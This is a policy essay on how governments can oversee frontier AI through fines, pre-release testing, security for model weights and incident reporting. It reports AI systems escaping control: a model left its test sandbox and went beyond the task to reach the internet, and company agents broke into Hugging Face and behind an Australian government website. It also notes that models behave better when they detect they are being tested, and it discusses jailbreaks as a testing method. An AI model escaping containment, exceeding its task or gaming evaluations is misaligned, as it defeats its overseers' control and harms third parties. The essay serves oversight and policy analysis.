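The EU already allows fines above 6 per cent for other breaches. Its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent carries fines of up to 7 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). At the same 10 per cent odds, the invented firm would expect to lose €350 million. That would deter it from launching such a system but not from skipping an assessment of whether its model could escape human control.

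Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and firms know it. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, less than 3 per cent of the maximum, which is 10 per cent of turnover. If the invented firm expected a fine of €500 million, the early release would be profitable unless the firm saw at least a 60 per cent chance of paying. Staff and sanctions can therefore partly substitute for each other. More investigators can raise the chance of detection, which criminologists generally find deters people more than severe punishment does, though most of their evidence concerns individuals rather than firms.

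American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of a turnover of $50 billion. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), a Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or at most $7.5 million for a violation lasting 30 days. Penalties of this size matter to a frontier developer mainly because bad publicity and lawsuits may accompany them.

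Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the invented firm earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing its products there would cost it about €830 million in sales each month. China has imposed this kind of sanction quickly. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the agency fined Didi 8 billion yuan, more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, and also fined two executives. The offences concerned data, so the case shows that the agency can hurt a large company, but not that it would do so over a dangerous model.

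These sums are all far smaller than the cost of a catastrophe. A company that caused a trillion euros of damage would go bankrupt long before paying for it all, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. The regulator therefore has to punish violations such as skipped tests and unreported incidents before anyone is hurt.

### Independence from industry and ministers

The Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and inspected their rigs. It therefore collected more revenue when the companies it inspected drilled more. An inspector general reported that one inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed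 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether cement had sealed the well, and the agency's rules did not require that test. The government then split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2008 TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike. The plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres. TEPCO reported the calculation to the safety agency on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of roughly that height disabled the plant. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan created a separate regulator in 2012, which in 2024 refused for the first time to let a reactor restart.

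These cases are well documented, but investigators studied them because a disaster had happened. Regulators that had conflicts of interest but avoided disaster receive less attention. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, and the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, Three Mile Island, happened five years later. Separating the two jobs removes one reason for a regulator to overlook problems, but it doesn't make the regulator competent.

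The conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it also applies to AI, because it depends on an agency's mission more than on the technology. The British institute belongs to the department charged with AI-driven growth, and the American center to a department that promotes American business. The AI Office, which the European Commission runs, has units for both AI safety and excellence in AI, according to the Commission. The small number of large AI firms probably makes the conflict worse. An offshore regulator can close one platform among thousands, but a government whose AI industry consists of two or three companies may regard action against any of them as an attack on national policy. Hiring also makes independence harder, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The AI Office's early recruits included someone from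 Google, and a regulator that refused such applicants would have trouble finding replacements.

Europe has fewer frontier developers to protect, so the pressure on the Commission comes mostly from abroad. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission would impose any fine on OpenAI, and it also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with Washington.

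Enforcement can also become arbitrary when a regulator is too close to ministers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complains that no American agency clearly has the job of judging whether AI companies keep their commitments, and that no threshold defines a failure. The executive has already imposed export controls on a leading developer with little public justification, and an official has threatened to do the same to companies that don't "cooperate". Cato opposes most regulation, but its point should also worry people who want more, because a company punished for displeasing the White House learns to please it, which may have nothing to do with making its models safer.

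## What does government testing before release catch?

Government testers are good at finding skills in a new model that would help an attacker, and weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep attackers from using those skills. Developers have often fixed the weaknesses. Cases where a test kept a dangerous model off the market are much harder to find, and the institutes that do most of the testing have no power to block a release.

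### How a test works

Before a test, the developer and the institute agree on which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, and what they may publish. The version matters because when a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers may not always do this, though, and testers who get only the public version have to get around its refusals before they can measure what it can do. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments.

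The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance from the model that a determined user could. Testers connect it to tools such as a command line, let it try many times and pay for it to work longer. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that ten times as much computing budget improved models' results on simulated network attacks by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Finding a dangerous skill is therefore strong evidence that the model has it, but testers who find nothing may simply have stopped too early.

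The testers then put the safeguards back and try to defeat them. Their main method is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a range of harmful requests, so one skilled person can find it and share it with many unskilled people.

The institute reports its findings to the developer. The public may see a summary, often in the developer's launch documents. The law determines who can act on a bad result.

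| Arrangement | Who decides whether a test happens? | Who decides on release after a bad result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer | The developer | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI |
| Mandatory testing | The legislature | The developer, though a regulator may order changes or impose a fine | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
| Approval before release | The legislature | The government | China's assessment of public chatbots; American approval of new drugs |

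In the EU, developers do the required testing themselves, and China's assessment mainly tests what a chatbot says.

### What the tests have found

The UK institute has published the most detailed results on hacking. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations, solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025.

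The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts.

The simulated company had no staff defending it, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended network, though many real networks are not well defended.

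Safeguards are getting better, but experts can still break them. In December 2025 the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop most casual misusers but would hardly hinder a state or a well-funded group.

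CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but it has published few of the results. Its best-known report, from September 2025, concerns the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, which is a reason for some caution about a result that favours American models, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. CAISI tested the model after DeepSeek had published the weights, so it could warn users but could not get the model repaired before release.

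A newer American test covers requests that are not obviously malicious. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help make a useful material or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best scoring roughly 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the models' willingness to answer did not depend on whether the risk was high and the benefit low. A safeguard that mostly screens for openly harmful requests would miss a patient user who asked for the same knowledge in innocent-sounding pieces.

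The British and American institutes also jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. In the American part of the o1 test, the model solved 45 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. Both institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited. A wider network of institutes has also run joint exercises, but its members learned more about how to test models than about how dangerous the models were, because small differences in set-up could change the results.

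These tests mostly measure how much a model can help a person who wants to cause harm. Tests of what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm are less developed, though they matter more for loss of control. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual.

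### When a finding changed a model

In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with a trick to hijack the agent, they would have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI reported fixing the problem within one business day. The UK institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards, and OpenAI changed its software, enforcement or filters in response to some of them. In the same month as OpenAI's report, Anthropic said it had redesigned its safeguards after government testers found one jailbreak, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

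These are real improvements, but the accounts come from the companies, which had reason to advertise their cooperation. The accounts also don't show whether the companies' own testers would have found the same faults a little later.

When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it sent back had a configuration error, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. Nothing suggests that the error was deliberate. A regulator with a veto could have delayed the release until it had tested a working version.

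The clearest case of a government delaying a model by request is in the United States, and the delay does not seem to have followed from a published test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026 but, at the government's request, started with a small group of trusted partners, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reported that OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default. Washington was able to delay a leading model for about twelve days by asking, but without seeing any test findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

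### The American framework

The government made that request while it was still writing its rules for such reviews. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to set up the voluntary review, which can last up to 30 days, and a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark counts as a "covered frontier model", which developers can show to the government before other trusted partners get it.

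The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The order expressly rules out reading this part as authority to require licensing or clearance before release.

The administration finalized the framework at the start of August and has been reluctant to show it to anyone. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that three AI companies had commented on a draft. Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed at the White House, who spoke to the same outlet for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

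- It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
- It excludes open models.
- Various administration officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with a detailed log of everyone who uses it.

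The framework excludes open models, which is strange from the standpoint of catastrophic risk. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so a review before release is worth most for these models. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and all five major American laboratories take part. But nothing in the order connects those results to the list of covered models.

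Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, and that smaller and open-source developers feared the rules would entrench the largest firms. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the government to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to enforce its request for the records (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government then handed over 132 pages, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which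 models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because developers who knew the questions could train models to fail them, and a detailed hacking benchmark might help hackers. But the government could publish who decides, by when, and how a company can object, and still keep the test questions secret. The EU's criteria for classifying models are public, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

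### Licensing by another name?

Adam Conner, of the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Slaughter and May explain that the directive covered foreign nationals and followed concerns about jailbreaks. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except on Mythos for organisations outside the US. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the suspension. Conner argues that a company that has watched this happen to a rival will not feel free to decline.

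People with quite different politics agree with him. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, an analyst wrote that the order had created involuntary preapproval in practice, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this. I think they are right about the pressure, but "licensing" is a generous word for it. A licensing system tells applicants what they must show and gives reasons when it refuses, whereas here a company has to guess. The NSA also both sets the standard and judges who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this and proposes adding independent, federally funded research centres as assessors and publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

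The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, because the order builds a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory regime would need. The claim is true for hacking. Congress could write a law around such a benchmark, and a later administration would inherit the people who know how to run it.

Since October, changes in Washington have mostly concerned who does the testing and who hears about it. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some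 critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre money and attention. Either could happen, and outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell which while the centre publishes no results.

NIST has continued to publish some work. On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives a person beyond what they could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Good uplift studies would be valuable because a model's exam score is weak evidence of whether a beginner could use it to build a weapon.

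The companies that signed September's White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no technical standards for what the auditor must test, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so these audits cannot replace a government test.

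### What a veto did in 1961

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, is the best-known case for giving a reviewer the power to block a product. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month before.

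Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety poor and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly, despite pressure from the company. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients and began asking for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

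In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. The usual estimate is that the drug affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, had seen no data showing that it caused birth defects. She could refuse approval because the company had to convince her that the drug was safe, and the delay lasted until the link was discovered elsewhere. An AI institute with similar doubts could send them to the developer but could not stop the launch. The 30-day limit in the American framework is like Kelsey's 60-day limit, except that she could restart the clock.

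The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The evidence against thalidomide came from countries that had let people take it. Developers often launch a frontier model in many countries at once, so a cautious government may have no one else's experience to learn from. Releasing a model to a small group first could supply some.
- Keeping the drug out of American pharmacies protected Americans. A veto on an AI model protects a country much less if the developer is based abroad.
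- Drug reviewers knew roughly what to ask for, such as data on how the body absorbs the drug. AI testers are still working out their methods, so an AI veto would stop more harmless models and pass more dangerous ones.
- Refusals have costs too. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter drug law Congress passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists dispute how much of the fall was due to the law.

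The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market but had little control over what Richardson-Merrell did with it while the company's application was pending. During that time, the company gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who handed them to patients as part of a supposed trial. Those tablets caused some of the 17 American cases of harm to children. Congress and the FDA then tightened the rules on trials as well as sales.

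Testing before release misses harm that AI models cause during development. The agents that broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were still being tested by their developers. To close this gap, a government would have to examine a model before its developer let it use tools or reach the internet. At the August briefings, however, American officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible.

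## How does the security of AI laboratories bear on a state's risk?

A government can make a developer test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and withdraw it if something goes wrong. These measures all depend on the developer, so they don't constrain someone who has stolen the weights. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a thief also lacks a developer's legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful.

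Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND based partly on interviews with about 30 experts, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A thief needs only the weights, some chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

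A stolen model is also more dangerous than the one the developer sells, because the developer's monitoring stays on its own servers and the thief can remove the other safeguards by retraining the model, without needing a jailbreak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an unrestricted version could then spread widely. If the thief shared it with only a few people, Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop it spreading further, though they could hardly be sure they had succeeded.

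How much the theft of an AI model raises catastrophic risk depends on the thief. Criminals or terrorists might use the model in an attack or post it online. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep the model to itself and use it to catch up, and its government has reasons not to start a pandemic. But the theft would shrink the developer's lead, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause a dangerous model unless it has a significant lead.

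An intelligence service can also lose control of what it holds. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later the WannaCry software, which used one of them, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw, which would not be possible for a stolen model.

### Known thefts and leaks

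Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and one of Mistral's in January 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, so any one recipient could leak the weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that laboratories are secure. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of never become public.

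A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Securing the weights does not prevent this process, called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six firms of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

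Know-how is even harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some training methods in a brief conversation. Weights are large files, so a company is more likely to notice when someone copies them out of its systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined its levels by the attacker a developer could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

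| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it adds, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Good practice applied everywhere, with every copy of the weights monitored |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few people with access, and software that makes copying difficult |
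| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limits built into hardware, and four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, and eight independent layers |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 is mostly the priority a state gives to the theft. Leading agencies can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful of level 5 operations. A rival government would presumably use a level 5 operation to steal a model it considered decisive.

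The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also offered its lists as rough benchmarks, not as a standard for certifying companies. Placing a company at level 3 is therefore a judgement on which competent assessors could differ.

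In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Reaching it can also take years, because some of the measures change how companies build data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at a detailed standard, therefore starts with construction, hardware purchases and other slow work. According to the standard, this work has to begin now if level 5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A government that waited to order this protection until a model was a top-priority target for theft would be too late.

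### Where developers stand

Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 some developers had committed to protecting their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment. Anthropic's published standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as less targeted state hacking. Stelling and colleagues quote the company as saying it expects to need a higher standard against state-level theft, and criticise it for setting no measurable target for how well its defences must work.

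On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)).

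This fits Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company conceded that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company with that weakness would be just short of it. Anthropic also maintained that no leading developer had reached the required security level. If so, the most capable American models are probably safe from most criminals, but not from the states most likely to want them.

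Developers have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, but that incentive doesn't reflect the harm a thief might do to everyone else. According to Rosen, better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that took these steps alone would fall behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

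### Publishing a policy and reaching a level

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that the law specifies no particular standard, so a developer that described level 2 security and kept to it would comply.

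The security part of the EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text has signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside criminals, in view of what their models can do. They then have to meet that goal, with measures such as these or an equivalent:

- a register of every device that holds the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
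- background checks on staff who might get access;
- regular security reviews by outsiders, where appropriate.

The developer must also explain to the AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's study.

The Code does not fix a level, though, and it covers foreign states only as "other expected threat actors", not among the attackers that every signatory must consider. Two days before the Financial Times report, the NSA had called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a significant but not immediate threat to encryption. A developer of such a model could hardly claim that it did not expect states to try to steal it. The main test of this part of the Code is whether the AI Office would reject a goal that left states out.

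| Government | Main published measure | Must a developer reach a set level? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act duty to secure models with systemic risk, detailed in the Code | No; it sets its own goal and defends it to the AI Office |
| California | SB 53 | No; it publishes its practices and follows them |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409 | No; cooperation is voluntary |
| UK | Voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity (January 2025) | No |
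| China | Graded protection of computer networks | Yes, but for networks in general |

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, operators must grade their networks on a five-step scale and meet the requirements for their grade. Networks at the third grade or above also need a yearly outside assessment. The scale ranks networks by the damage a breach would cause and is unrelated to RAND's. Its general standards date from 2019, before model weights were an obvious target. Still, it is a rare case of a government setting the required protection itself, and a regulator could build a rule for weights on it.

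American federal policy relies more on helping laboratories than on imposing duties on them. Executive Order 14409 makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft, and Slaughter and May report that it also sets up a clearinghouse in the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The warning about distillation was also a form of help. But Bengio and colleagues found that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, and Rosen was still asking Washington to share it a year later. The most useful help may be secret, so published measures could understate what the American and British agencies do.

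US nuclear power plants have a duty to reach a set level of security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an attacking force that every plant must be able to defeat, and it stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years to test the guards. Owners don't have to defend their plants against a foreign state, because that is the government's job. Responsibility for AI security could be divided in a similar way, with companies required to reach level 3 and the state helping them go beyond it. Belfield proposes first requiring companies to tell the government what protections they have, then making the rules stricter as models improve, and bringing in the intelligence agencies at levels 4 and 5.

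The division is harder to maintain for AI because foreign armies rarely attack power plants, whereas state hackers can try to steal weights every day from another continent. A government can also steal weights from companies in its own country. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect where intelligence services operate against domestic companies, which matters for any developer choosing where to build data centres.

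### Models that anyone can download

Guarding a model's weights is pointless once its developer has published them. The EU Code therefore exempts from its security requirements any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This is sensible in principle, but a model that is less capable overall could still be more capable in biology.

Laboratory security therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap were eight months, perfect security at every closed laboratory would give a state about eight months to strengthen its defences before a dangerous ability became widely available. The state could not lengthen the delay by guarding its own companies better if the open models came from abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says that its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best from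 Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a good example. Hugging Face's investigators turned to open models because the safeguards on closed ones misclassified their work as an attack. But giving vetted defenders access to less restricted closed models would meet the same need without giving attackers the weights.

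### Secrecy against scrutiny

Outside testing can conflict with security because testers need much of the same access a thief wants. The EU Code calls for developers to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, a view of its internal workings, and to protect the model against the risks this access creates. Much of the conflict is avoidable, because a tester can usually query a model through a restricted connection without being able to copy it. The conflict remains for research on the model's internals, which needs deeper access.

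The highest security levels make outside oversight even harder. RAND's level 5 requires the same protection as top-secret intelligence, which would probably shut out most independent researchers and any foreign regulator. The Code already lets companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national security law requires it. An American laboratory at level 5 might therefore be the hardest for Europe to supervise, even if it were the best protected against theft.

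Secrecy can also hide poor security. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The public then can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph describes a strong defence or a weak one. Someone independent has to read the full text, as the auditors in Illinois will from 2028. The nuclear regulator keeps the details of its mock attacks secret but reports the overall results to Congress every year. An AI regulator could similarly publish the security level each developer has reached and the date of its last test, which would be of little use to a competent hacker.

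### Keeping a developer's own models in

Good security against theft doesn't ensure that a developer can contain its own systems. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face after the company set them a hacking challenge.

Some defences, such as a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, work whether a spy or the model itself is trying to move the weights. The EU Code treats models as possible insider threats and calls for developers to run them in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out. But an agent with internet access can break into another company without moving its own weights, so a developer could reach level 4 and still fail to prevent an attack like July's.

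## Do disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower rules warn a government in time?

Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower rules mostly did not warn governments in time in 2026. Between April and July, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside computer systems. The companies did not have to report this to California, where both have their headquarters, because its law does not require a report of such a break-in when nobody is killed or injured. Australia took 84 days to learn that an agent had opened files behind a government website, and it found out from an email to a public inbox.

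### Four channels

A government can learn about a dangerous model from what the developer publishes or reports in confidence, from incident reports, or from the developer's staff. California's SB 53 uses all four.

| Channel | What it reveals | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety documents | How the developer says it manages catastrophic risk, and a summary of its assessments of each new model | Anyone | By the time of release; changes to the framework within 30 days |
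| Confidential reports | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when, and whether it concerned internal use | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclosures by staff | Dangers or breaches of the law that the company may want to hide | The state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager | Whenever an employee decides to speak |

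Published documents can give the earliest warning. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a closed-off test system in April 2026 after a researcher asked it to do so and send a message. It then went beyond the task and found a way onto the open internet. Anthropic published an account of this well before the July attack on Hugging Face. Officials could have known that a frontier model might leave its test environment, but SB 53 gives the state no power to respond to a worrying document if the developer is following its own framework.

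Confidential reports can contain details that a company would not publish. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, allows the Office of Emergency Services to show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. But the developer bases the summaries on its own assessments, so the state cannot learn from them about anything the developer has missed.

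### Thresholds and deadlines

Incident reports are the channel designed for urgent warnings. The American and European rules differ a great deal in what they cover.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
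| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident has happened |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

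If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a Californian developer's best model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to tell the state. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to SB 53 limited some reportable categories to cases of actual harm. Requiring harm before a stolen model must be reported is a serious mistake, because the theft is the last moment when anyone could prepare for its misuse.

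When a report is due also depends on when the deadline begins to run. In Europe, it runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under SB 53, it runs from discovery, but the law does not define the word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define "discover" themselves. A company could reasonably decide that it discovers an incident when an engineer sees a strange log, or when its legal department finishes a review several weeks later.

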